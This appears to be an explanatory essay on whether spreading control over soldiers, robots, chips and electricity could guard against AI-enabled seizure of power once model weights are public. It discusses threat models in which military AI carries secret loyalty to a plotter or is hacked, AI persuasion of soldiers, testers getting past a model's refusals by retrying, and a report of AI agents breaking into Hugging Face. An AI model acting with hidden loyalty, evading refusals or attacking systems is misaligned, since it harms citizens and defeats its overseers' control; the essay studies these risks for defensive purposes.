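# Control of robots, drones, chips and electricity as a safeguard against power seizure when AI models are freely available

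## The argument that taking power requires physical means

Control over physical resources is a proposed safeguard against the use of artificial intelligence (AI) to seize political power. These resources are what a person or group needs to use force or to run AI on a large scale: soldiers and police, robots and drones, the magnets and chips that go into machines, and electricity. The better-known safeguard is to guard the AI models themselves, but several companies now publish capable models as files that anyone can download, and nobody can guard a file that thousands of strangers already hold. If taking power still requires physical means, then spreading control over those means among many people or groups could provide some of the protection that guarding the files no longer does.

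### Why nobody can recall a released model

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during long and expensive training, that determine how the model responds to what a user types. Anyone with the weights and enough computer hardware can run or alter the model without the developer's permission. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that the term "open source" overstates how open most of these models are, since their developers often withhold the training data and code.

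Once a model's weights are public, copies spread and the developer loses most of its means of control. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, a developer can monitor users, ban them, filter their requests or withdraw the model only while it controls access. It can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people with the weights can often undo that training. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI's testers got round the refusals with a few repeat attempts, without having to undo its training. Licence terms also offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues point to Meta's models, which allegedly ended up in Chinese military use although the licence forbade it.

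Open models trail the best closed ones by months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reports an average gap of four months from January 2026 onwards on an index that combines many tests, slightly wider than in October 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer figure, measuring each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when the weights came out a month earlier, and by this measure it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which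 case the real gap is larger.

Some other measurements put open models further behind. On hacking tasks, AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for a later model. *How far behind are open models?* analysed 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public test data and 8 to 10 months on those with private data, which suggests that public tests overstate how close open models are. The gap may also grow. In Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the estimate for Chinese models rises to as much as nine months, partly because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms. On these figures, a closed developer has between two and ten months before anyone can download a comparable model.

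Someone who has a model's file still needs enough hardware to run it at scale. Kimi K3 is too large to run realistically on local machines. The research firm RedMonk listed it among the strongest open models of mid-2026, in an analysis that @IT summarised in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year or less. Hardware therefore limits how many copies someone can run, and how soon, more than whether they can run one at all.

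### The argument in four premises

The case for relying on physical control goes like this:

1. **Software alone cannot hold ground, arrest people or make weapons.** Those things take actuation, meaning people or machines that turn a decision into a physical effect. But someone with good enough software may be able to persuade, pay or hack their way into control of people and machines that already exist.
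2. **Physical inputs, unlike files, cannot be copied, and they are slow to build.** A second copy of a model takes minutes, and a second chip factory takes years. This could stop being true if AI systems take over the design work and the factory work as well.
3. **Governments and companies can divide control over these inputs,** so that no single person or body can use an input alone, or deny it to everyone else. The trouble is that those with the authority to divide control are often those who would lose by it.
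4. **Divided control denies any small group sufficient means.** A great deal hangs on the word "sufficient", because some coups have needed very few soldiers.

If all four hold, AI could greatly help a would-be ruler but would not be enough to take over a country, even if everyone had the same model files. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) propose a similar approach to preventing an extreme concentration of power. They would spread data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keep advanced AI available to many parties, so wide access to AI is part of the protection they propose.

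### How AI could help a small group take power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the most detailed account of what the safeguard would have to stop in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, which was well beyond the systems that existed when they wrote in April 2025. They argue that a handful of people, or even one person, could use such AI to stage a coup, including in an established democracy. They name three risk factors.

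- **Singular loyalty.** Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them, and so remove the check that people provide when they refuse an order.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone, most likely an executive at an AI company, could build systems that appear to serve an institution but covertly serve that person. If those systems go on to design their successors, the hidden loyalty could pass down until it reaches military machines.
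- **Exclusive access.** A few people could have far stronger AI than everyone else, because they run the leading project or because they can demand access on security grounds.

Open weights most directly affect exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues accept that a small group would still find it hard to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, since different actors could keep each other in check. This supports open release, but the strength of the argument depends on how fast the frontier moves. The paper cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that software improvements alone bring three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent paragraph, and ChatGPT. Epoch AI put the average lag between closed and open models at four months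 in early 2026. That lag matters little at today's pace, but it could become decisive if progress sped up that much, and open models would then be a poor check on whoever held the newest closed one.

Open weights, however, probably make singular loyalty easier to achieve. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to suit themselves, and no developer is in a position to object.

Davidson and colleagues then describe how a coup might actually happen. Four of their routes rely on military AI:

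- The armed forces buy autonomous weapons that give too much weight to one person's orders, and that person orders a coup.
- The weapons carry a secret loyalty to somebody outside the chain of command.
- An attacker hacks many military machines at once, perhaps through a flaw that they all share.
- A company or an official builds a separate force, quickly and in secret.

They also describe familiar kinds of coups and democratic backsliding that involve no military robots, in which AI supplies strategy, propaganda and obedient administrators. Plotters carried out more than 200 successful coups without such robots between 1950 and 2010.

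These routes have very different physical requirements. Someone who misuses, subverts or hacks the army's own machines does not need to buy any hardware, because the state has already paid for it. Restrictions on supply come too late to stop this, so what matters is who can command the machines. The secret build-out needs factories and large amounts of materials, chips and electricity. Davidson and colleagues observe that building a serious military force is today "inherently slow and visible", so others would notice a private army and shut it down. They fear that AI could make the work fast and discreet by designing and manufacturing weapons without human workers who might talk. Physical control is most promising against this route, provided that the inputs stay scarce and someone tracks where they go.

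### Why a fraction of the armed forces may be enough

A coup can succeed with very few soldiers. Davidson and colleagues cite the 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin), in which 60 troops deposed the president, and the 1981 coup in Ghana, which 10 soldiers carried out. Such small groups cannot defeat an army, but they succeed when the rest of the army does not intervene.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains the mechanism, drawing on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their colleagues, so most side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters mainly need to make everyone expect the same winner. They take over a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, occupy a few important buildings and threaten the commanders who might contradict the story. When no one speaks up, people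 take the silence for agreement. In Davidson's example, a tenth of the military is enough even though most of the others prefer the old government, because none of them can safely find out what the others think.

He applies the same reasoning to machines. If 10% of a military's AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter, and the other 90% did nothing during a confused constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough to take power.

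However, the very small coups took place in countries with weak institutions, and Davidson himself says that mature democracies have been fairly robust against military coups. Machines also need not stand aside as nervous officers do. What the idle 90% would do depends on how their makers and commanders have set them up, and a state could in principle instruct them to defend the lawful government. Still, the point seriously weakens the fourth premise as it stands. Splitting an army into ten equal commands would not help much if one could win while the other nine waited, so dividing control works only if the others can step in and actually do so.

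### Seizing power and holding it

A coup may take only a day or two, and it requires a modest amount of force in the right places, some control over communications, and surprise. To stay in power afterward, a ruler needs enforcers (the soldiers, police and guards, human or machine, who carry out orders by force) across the whole country for years, as well as people or machines to run the economy.

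Regimes have fallen because they failed to meet that second requirement. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government after widespread dissatisfaction across many parts of society. The soldiers had the weapons, but the country did not function without everyone else's cooperation. Davidson and colleagues worry that advanced AI would remove this constraint, since a ruler who can replace strikers with machines has much less to fear from a strike.

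However, a regime that replaced its workforce with machines would depend on the suppliers of those machines, much as earlier rulers depended on their soldiers and workers. Robots wear out, chips need replacing, and data centres need constant power. An export ban on chips would not stop a coup lasting a few days, but it might matter a good deal three years later. Restricting an input can therefore be valuable against a lasting dictatorship even if it is useless against the initial seizure of power, unless the new ruler controls the supply.

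### The case for securing the models first

Many people who work on AI safety would start with the weights and what the models can do, rather than with robots, drones, chips and electricity. Their main reason is that release cannot be undone. AISI writes that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". It sees the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders with the best closed systems to repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. Özcan and colleagues would have developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. They think the absence of a catastrophe so far proves little, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.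 On safety, it didn’t*, says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". He says attackers adapt faster than defenders, and that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can.

Davidson and colleagues also propose strong security for AI models. There is good reason to worry about capability before hardware, because a plotter may use capability to get the hardware. A model that can find flaws in military software or design a cheap weapon makes it easier for someone who has the model file to acquire an armed force.

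Supporters of open release answer that open models also help defenders. As @IT recounts, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models, in 2026. Hugging Face tried to get help from closed models, but their guardrails blocked the requests. It then used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, to defend itself.

Two further difficulties seem more serious for the weights-first view. First, as Özcan and colleagues point out, when one company considers a model too dangerous to release openly, another can release a similar model with minimal evaluation. Holding back therefore delays open release by only months unless nearly every capable developer does it. Second, keeping the strongest models in few hands produces the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. Tight security protects against outsiders but can leave insiders with an enormous advantage. The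 months of delay may be well worth having, but securing models cannot be the whole answer to power seizure.

The argument about physical means covers only taking and keeping political power. Much of the dispute over open weights concerns other harms, which need very little hardware. Epoch AI reports that GLM 5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Dividing control over robots or magnets would not prevent such attacks. Biological weapons are harder to place, because making one takes materials and laboratory skill, though not on the scale needed to govern a country. Misuse of this sort calls for different defences from those against a seizure of power.

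### Four questions to ask of every physical input

The argument has to be tested separately for each input, using the same four questions, because soldiers, drones and power stations have little in common.

1. **Is the input needed to take or keep power?** The answer may differ for the two, and a ruler may have a substitute.
2. **Who controls it today?** An input is a chokepoint if it has so few suppliers or controllers that one of them can deny it to others. Concentration can refer to suppliers, owners or countries, and these come apart: fifty competing factories in one country are fifty suppliers, but one government can stop them all. A chokepoint is also no protection if the person who controls it is the one trying to seize power.
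3. **What happened when someone withheld it?** Embargoes, refusals and shut-offs have a record, and how the targets coped is better evidence than how scarce the input looks on paper.
4. **How long does it take to do without it?** This is the workaround time, the period a party needs to replace the input or manage without it after a cut-off. A workaround time of several months is long compared with a coup and short compared with a dictatorship. It also shrinks in practice if the party saw the cut-off coming and filled its warehouses first.

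## Soldiers and police whose obedience rulers need

Soldiers and police are the oldest physical input to political power, and every state has them. To hold a country, a ruler needs either them or something that can do their work. Most states recruit them at home, so a foreign supplier can rarely cut them off. But each soldier or police officer can refuse to obey, so a very large number of people each have a small share of control over the use of force.

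AI could weaken that control by letting machines take over the enforcers' work, or by persuading or paying people to do things they would otherwise refuse. How much this matters depends on how well refusal has worked so far.

### How refusal limits a ruler

According to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a discontented security force can overthrow the government, stand by while others overthrow it, or refuse particular orders. A government therefore has to avoid antagonising its own forces or doing too much harm to the part of the population they come from.

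Take an order to clear protesters from a city square. It has to pass through many people:

1. The ruler gives the order to senior commanders, who may refuse it or talk the ruler out of it.
2. Officers further down turn the order into instructions for particular units. They can delay, or send too few people to do the job.
3. The soldiers on the square decide whether to fire. They can stand aside, go home or join the crowd.

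Soldiers and police decide whether to obey partly by guessing what everyone else will do. A soldier who refuses alone can expect severe punishment, but a government can hardly punish a whole regiment. In a hypothetical company of 100 soldiers, each will refuse to fire only if he expects at least 30 others to refuse. If they all expect ten refusals, nobody refuses, but if they all expect forty, everybody does, even though their opinion of the ruler is the same in both cases. Coup plotters seize radio stations to change what soldiers expect of each other.

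*Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak, 2020) draws on earlier research to describe the same mechanism in popular uprisings: soldiers become much more likely to defect once they think the government will fall. In East Germany in 1989, large-scale defections followed the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's decision not to intervene. Commanders also avoid ordering deployments that might divide their troops, so the prospect of refusal can prevent an order from being given.

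Tunisia shows that soldiers' obedience depends heavily on whether they think they can win. The army resented helping to put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984, but there are no accounts of insubordination. It was well funded, had good reason to keep the president in power and had no trouble dealing with the revolts. A later president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, kept the army small and short of resources. In 2011 the units least able to handle large riots defected first, and others soon joined them or did nothing.

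### What happened when forces withheld obedience

The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), a study of 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Most aimed to remove a regime, end a foreign occupation or secede. Stephan and Chenoweth counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. By that measure, 53% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of violent ones.

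They also recorded whether the security forces defected, counting only large-scale breakdowns in carrying out the regime's orders, not individual desertions. Such breakdowns occurred in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones. They report that defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed, but this figure compares the ratio of successes to failures with and without defections, not the probability of success. It also comes from only 94 campaigns, so its exact size is unreliable. For violent campaigns, the effect was not statistically significant.

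Stephan and Chenoweth accept that their design cannot establish causes, and the data do not record whether soldiers defected before or after the campaign was winning. This is a serious problem because, under the expectation mechanism, soldiers will abandon a ruler who is already losing, so some of the defections may have resulted from the campaign's success. The data set also probably misses many nonviolent movements that a regime crushed at the start, which would make refusal look more effective than it was.

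Researchers also dispute whether peaceful protest works better than violence. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) re-examined Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. They found that the book misreported some results in ways that favoured its argument, and that its conclusions did not hold under modest changes to the statistical models. Chenoweth's website lists an erratum and corrected tables from April 2026. Crabtree and Holbein claim only that the data do not show a large advantage for peaceful protest, not that it backfires. What makes soldiers refuse orders, against either kind of campaign, matters more to a would-be ruler than which kind works better.

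The 2008 article found that nonviolent methods had no statistically significant effect on whether security forces defected, a weaker result than its reputation suggests. *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025) offers the explanation that earlier studies lumped together very different kinds of disloyalty. It separates them and finds that nonviolent campaigns made forces more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support, while desertion and switching sides were more likely in violent campaigns. Shirking may well be enough to stop a crackdown, for example if troops ordered to clear a square stand and watch instead.

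By the same figures, nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a large-scale defection by soldiers. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians or officials may change sides even when soldiers do not, as happened in many of the European revolutions of 1989. This matters for the argument about physical means because a ruler with perfectly obedient soldiers might still depend on civil servants, engineers and taxpayers.

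### When soldiers hold fire and when they shoot

Algeria's army violently put down protests in 1988, then staged a coup and fought a civil war in the 1990s. But when the Hirak, a mass protest movement, began in 2019, the army abandoned President Abdelaziz Bouteflika and showed considerable restraint towards the protesters.

Between April 2019 and February 2020, Grewal surveyed 2,235 people who said they served in the Algerian military (*Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria*, 2023). He attributes the military's restraint toward protesters to the protesters' nonviolence, their efforts to befriend soldiers, and a belief within the military that the repression of the 1990s had been a mistake. In an experiment within the survey, respondents were more willing to repress protests after reading about protesters who threatened the military's own interests. They were also more willing after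 reading that Russia, Algeria's main arms supplier, had repeated its support for the regime.

The finding about Russia suggests that a foreign supplier can influence soldiers without delivering or withholding anything, perhaps by changing their view of who will win. But Grewal recruited the survey's respondents through two Facebook advertisements, so they chose to take part, and their military status was self-reported. Answering questions about repression is also much easier than disobeying an officer in the street.

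Civilians also guess how soldiers will behave. *Military Conscription and Nonviolent Resistance* reports an online experiment during the same protests. Algerians who were reminded that their army consists largely of conscripts expected less repression and said they were more willing to protest. Activists thought that officers might want to defend the regime but that conscripts would identify with the crowd. A conscript army may therefore restrain a ruler even before any soldier refuses an order, because more people dare to protest.

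But the same reasoning explains why some armies do shoot protesters. According to *Why Algeria's army abandoned Bouteflika*, published by Brookings, a Washington research institute, a critical factor is whether the soldiers come from the same group as the protesters. In Syria in 2011, soldiers from the Alawite minority, to which the ruling family belonged, were willing to fire on Sunni protesters. In Egypt in 2013, largely secular soldiers fired on Islamist protesters. A ruler who fills the forces with members of one ethnic, tribal or ideological group can make refusal much less likely, at least when the protesters come mainly from outside that group.

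Training and organisation can have a similar effect. Dworschak studied how states divided up their security forces in 144 campaigns in 91 countries between 1981 and 2006. He distinguishes forces that a government splits up for fear of a coup from forces that specialise in different tasks, such as riot control and conventional war. In his model, an average country with a low risk of a coup had a 76% chance of a defection in a given year of a campaign if its forces had no specialisation, and a 14% chance if they had a medium level. He argues that specialised forces defect less because they are better at putting down revolts and therefore expect to win. However, he did not measure what the soldiers believed.

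Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) note in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* that brutal repression can end a nonviolent campaign quickly, as can widespread defection. Human enforcers are a real but unreliable check on rulers, and this check is weakest where a ruler has had years to choose who serves in the army and police.

### What would change if machines did the work

A ruler who picks loyal soldiers still has to keep them loyal. Replacing them with machines might remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have served their citizens' interests fairly well largely because they need citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. If AI systems take over these roles, the government has less reason to care what people want, and people lose the means to make it care.

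On this argument, automated security forces would have no families among the protesters and no convictions of their own, so the government would lose little by antagonising the population. AI would also make the forces more powerful through much larger-scale surveillance and autonomous military units. A government might then predict unrest and shut it down before it put any pressure on those in power. This would deprive the population of revolution, historically its last resort.

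Rulers could stop needing the obedience of soldiers and police without anyone planning it. Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on a small group that sets out to take power, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual process driven by ordinary incentives. States that rely on human soldiers may fall behind rivals that do not. Governments may also prefer AI systems to officials because the systems, if successfully controlled, do not take bribes, build up rival centres of power or object on grounds of conscience. Each step could look like a sensible improvement in efficiency, and crime might fall.

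The paper supports this mostly with reasoning and historical comparison, since no state has yet replaced its army or police with machines. Its closest comparison is with "rentier states", which are funded largely by income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. These governments can use the money to keep the army and social elites loyal, and their citizens tend to participate less in politics. The comparison offers some support, but rentier states still employ human soldiers.

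The condition "if successfully controlled" also matters, because machines need people to program, repair and supply them. Those people could refuse as soldiers can, but there would be far fewer of them. If 50 operators could do the work of 5,000 police officers, a ruler would need only 50 people willing to fire on a crowd, and could choose each of them personally. Automation could therefore remove most of the protection long before it replaced everyone. Surveillance alone could also weaken the protection, because soldiers who know that software reads their messages will find it harder to learn that their colleagues also want to refuse.

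### Whether AI could persuade the soldiers instead

Davidson and colleagues list persuasion among the capabilities that could help someone stage a coup. A sufficiently persuasive AI might talk existing soldiers into obeying, so a power-seeker may not need to replace them with robots. The shortage of military robots would then offer little protection.

The most thorough evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at AISI, the University of Oxford and other institutions. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the position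 again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders in the first experiment were members of the public, top performers from a persuasion tournament and elite competitive debaters. Some of the debaters returned for the second experiment after being coached, and the persuaders in the third were professional canvassers. All except the members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics.

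| Who did the persuading | Preparation | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 16 hours of paid preparation in all | 9.7 |
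| AI models, first two experiments | Instructions to persuade with information | 13.9 |

No individual human's estimated effect was clearly larger than the AI average. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted how much people changed their minds. The number of accurate claims predicted it less well, and participants mostly could not tell when a persuader was making things up.

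In the last experiment, people could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the comparison group. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity raised it by about 7 pence. So the AI changed what people did with real money, although the sums were tiny.

In a follow-up five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months after the last experiment.

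None of this comes close to testing whether AI could command an army. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a conversation, and they risked nothing by changing their minds. A soldier who joins a coup risks prison or death, and has colleagues and officers who will argue the other way. Armies can also control which messages reach their troops. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even a very persuasive AI may be unable to reach the people it is meant to persuade. If the model has open weights, the government and the plotter's rivals can use it too.

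Because the effects of persuasion fade, a ruler who relied on AI persuasion to hold a country would have to keep persuading soldiers and police for years. A plotter trying to seize power would need the effect to last only a day or two. The plotter might only have to convince soldiers that their commander had already changed sides, without changing anyone's political views. An AI that quickly produces many plausible claims could be well suited to this, but the experiments did not test it. A unit that could phone headquarters could also check the claims.

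### Whether money could buy enough of them

Paying people is the other way to get around the need for obedient soldiers and police. European governments have accused Russian intelligence services of recruiting people online and paying them to carry out arson and sabotage. This helps the organiser because the people hired need not share the cause, know who is paying them or meet each other. An AI system could plausibly recruit, instruct and pay many people at once.

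But setting fire to a warehouse is a single act, and the organiser can accept a high rate of failure. Holding a capital takes people who turn up every day, act together and keep going under fire. People who work only for money may also leave when the danger rises or somebody else offers more. Rulers have always paid their soldiers, yet the historical data still include defections.

AI might make a force less likely to refuse orders together if it replaced the officers. Soldiers who live and train together can find out what the others think, and so can refuse together. Hired strangers who each take instructions from a phone cannot easily do that. But each of them would also be unsure whether anyone else would turn up, which may be tolerable for sabotage but is a poor basis for a force that has to fight. Nothing in the accusations of sabotage suggests that anyone has solved this problem, with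 or without AI.

### How long it takes to replace people who refuse

When enforcers refuse orders in large numbers, a ruler usually has very little time to replace them. Gates and colleagues found that widespread defection brings a nonviolent campaign to a relatively quick end. Before the refusals begin, the ruler has to have built a loyal force from a favoured group or trained specialised riot units. Machines, too, could replace the enforcers only if somebody had already built enough of them and put them under the ruler's command.

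A ruler who has already taken power has more time to replace human enforcers. Davidson and colleagues warn that someone could take power with human supporters and then replace even their closest allies with AI systems. The supporters' ability to refuse orders would protect everyone else only until the replacements were ready. How long it takes to work around human enforcers therefore depends mainly on how quickly anyone can produce machines that do their work.

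## Humanoid and four-legged robots

Humanoid robots have arms and usually legs, so they could in principle climb the same stairs, open the same doors and use the same equipment as soldiers and police officers. Four-legged robots, often called robot dogs, carry cameras and other loads over rough ground. No ruler needs either kind to take power today, because people can do the work. But replacing people who might refuse orders would require a very large number of robots that work reliably in streets and buildings.

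### Who makes them and how many

Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia of around 15,000 humanoids in 2025, and gives a Chinese market share of roughly 85%. BofA Global Research put the total at about 20,000, and Reuters cites its estimate that 95% of them were Chinese. By these estimates, China made between roughly 13,000 and 19,000 humanoids that year. Two Chinese companies, Unitree and AgiBot, each shipped more than 5,000, while American makers such as Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer.

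Output grew very quickly in 2026, but the counts still disagree:

| Who counted | Period | Humanoids shipped or sold |
|---|---|---|
| Omdia | 2025 | about 15,000 |
| BofA | 2025 | about 20,000 |
| DIGITIMES | First half of 2026 | over 22,000 |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | nearly 25,000 |
| Frost & Sullivan | First half of 2026 | 36,000 |
| Counterpoint | First nine months of 2026 | over 38,000 |

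The DIGITIMES figure comes from *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026). World Journal's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026) reports the figures from IDC and Frost & Sullivan, and ITHome's *今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) reports those from Counterpoint. The figures probably differ because the firms use different definitions. For example, each firm has to decide whether a torso with arms on a wheeled base is a humanoid, and whether to count orders or deliveries.

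The Chinese share is just as uncertain. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) and Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) give different shares, although both report on IDC data. The lower figure may cover robots delivered within China, and the higher one robots that Chinese companies made, wherever they were delivered. The share made by Chinese companies matters more to a government worried about being cut off.

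Supply is less concentrated by company than by country. According to Counterpoint, AgiBot had 28.8% of shipments in the third quarter of 2026, Unitree 26.1% and UBTech 19.8%. A customer who fell out with one of these Chinese companies could go to another, but the Chinese government could stop exports from all three, which makes China a chokepoint.

### Motors, gears and screws

A country that wants to make its own robots also needs the parts, and the hardest to make are in the joints. Each powered joint has an actuator, which usually combines an electric motor, sensors and a reducer. The reducer is a set of gears that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. Some joints also use a precision screw to turn rotation into straight-line motion. Small errors in the gear teeth or screw thread make a joint loose or wear it out early, and a humanoid has dozens of joints. The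 motors generally contain rare-earth magnets, which have their own supply problem.

American companies rely on Chinese hardware. CBS News notes that a humanoid design published in June 2026 by Nvidia, the American chip company, uses a body made by China's Unitree. But the title of the Business Times article *Why it's nearly impossible to build a robot without China* (2026) probably overstates the dependence. Wu's *China's real robot revolution is not about humanoids* points out that four companies with roots in Japan and Europe (Fanuc, ABB, Yaskawa and KUKA) dominated even China's own market for industrial robots before 2024. Precision joints for factory arms differ from the compact joints a walking machine needs, but the skills for making them overlap.

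China has already spent years replacing foreign robot suppliers with its own. IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026) describes a 2021 government plan that funded research to replace foreign suppliers of critical robot parts, and a 2023 plan that created demand by requiring ten sectors to adopt Chinese robots. Chinese companies' share of the country's industrial robot market rose from 30% to 57% in about a decade. This is the best available guide to the workaround time for a whole robot industry, and it suggests years rather than months, even with heavy subsidies and an enormous manufacturing base. A country could go faster by accepting worse or more expensive parts.

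It is hard to estimate how much avoiding Chinese suppliers would add to the price of a robot, but current prices are low. Frost & Sullivan's figures for the first half of 2026 imply average revenue of about $15,000 per humanoid. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for around $13,500, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus. Even if avoiding Chinese suppliers multiplied these prices several times, a government that badly wanted robots could pay. A warehouse operator might not, because it would compare the price with a worker's wage. Without such customers, a new industry would struggle to reach the volume that brings prices down.

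### What the robots can do outside demonstrations

Most humanoids now in use are far from doing police work. According to Counterpoint, most of the growth in the third quarter of 2026 came from robots that deal with the public in parks, shops and other venues. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots at one chain of theme parks by the end of the year. Unitree sells mostly to researchers, teachers, developers and people who want entertainment. Most humanoids in factories and warehouses are still in trials.

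At a robot sports event in China in August 2026, some robots ran the 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt, while others stumbled or misidentified obstacles. Speed on a clear track is weak evidence that a robot can search a cluttered flat, or tell a person who is surrendering from one who is reaching for a weapon. Reuters reports that humanoids still use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations.

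Reuters reached that conclusion in September 2026, after reviewing more than 100 Chinese military procurement notices, academic studies, patents and other documents. It found that military research on humanoids had sped up in 2025 and 2026, but no evidence that China had placed an armed humanoid in an operational unit. The documents include:

- an August 2025 study from the National University of Defense Technology, in which six robots work with troops to clear a building room by room, using equipment that its authors expected within five to ten years;
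- a tender from May 2025 to buy one humanoid, with installation and training;
- a budget of about $300,000, from June 2026, for a system to collect the data that humanoids need to learn to move and see;
- company materials for Fuxi, a full-size humanoid from the state-owned arms maker Norinco, which describe it as capable of sentry duty and patrols.

These are early steps involving small sums, and Reuters could not establish whether anyone had filled the tenders. The United States is also at an early stage. The US Army launched a competition for military humanoids in 2025, with up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts.

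For a competition in June 2025, the same Chinese university envisaged robots that would check identities, carry out discipline inspections and patrol military bases. These tasks are more relevant to domestic control than the urban assault, because guarding a gate is much easier than fighting through a building and a ruler needs many more guards than assault troops. A robot that could only do guard duty would still free loyal soldiers for harder work.

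Remote control could also make humanoids useful sooner. Norinco offers a system that lets a person operate Fuxi from a distance, which avoids the hardest problem, making the robot autonomous. But a ruler would then need about one obedient operator for each active robot, unless software could do most of the work and a person had to step in only occasionally.

Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Reuters that four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots would generally be cheaper than humanoids and easier to deploy in large numbers for reconnaissance and supply. Unitree is also among the leading makers of four-legged robots, and based its best-selling models on work funded by the US military. A state that restricted only humanoids would leave these alternatives available.

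### How many robots it would take to replace a police force

A hypothetical country of 50 million people with 300 police officers per 100,000 people would have 150,000 officers, and its ruler would need that many humanoids to replace them one for one. The rate of 300 is a round figure, and real countries may be above it or well below it.

| Measure of world output | Humanoids | How 150,000 compares |
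|---|---|---|
| Omdia's count for 2025 | 15,000 | 10 times as many |
| BofA's count for 2025 | 20,000 | 7.5 times as many |
| Counterpoint's count for January to September 2026 | 38,000 | About 4 times as many |
| IDC's forecast for 2030 | 750,000 | One fifth |
| BofA's forecast for 2030 | 1.2 million | One eighth |

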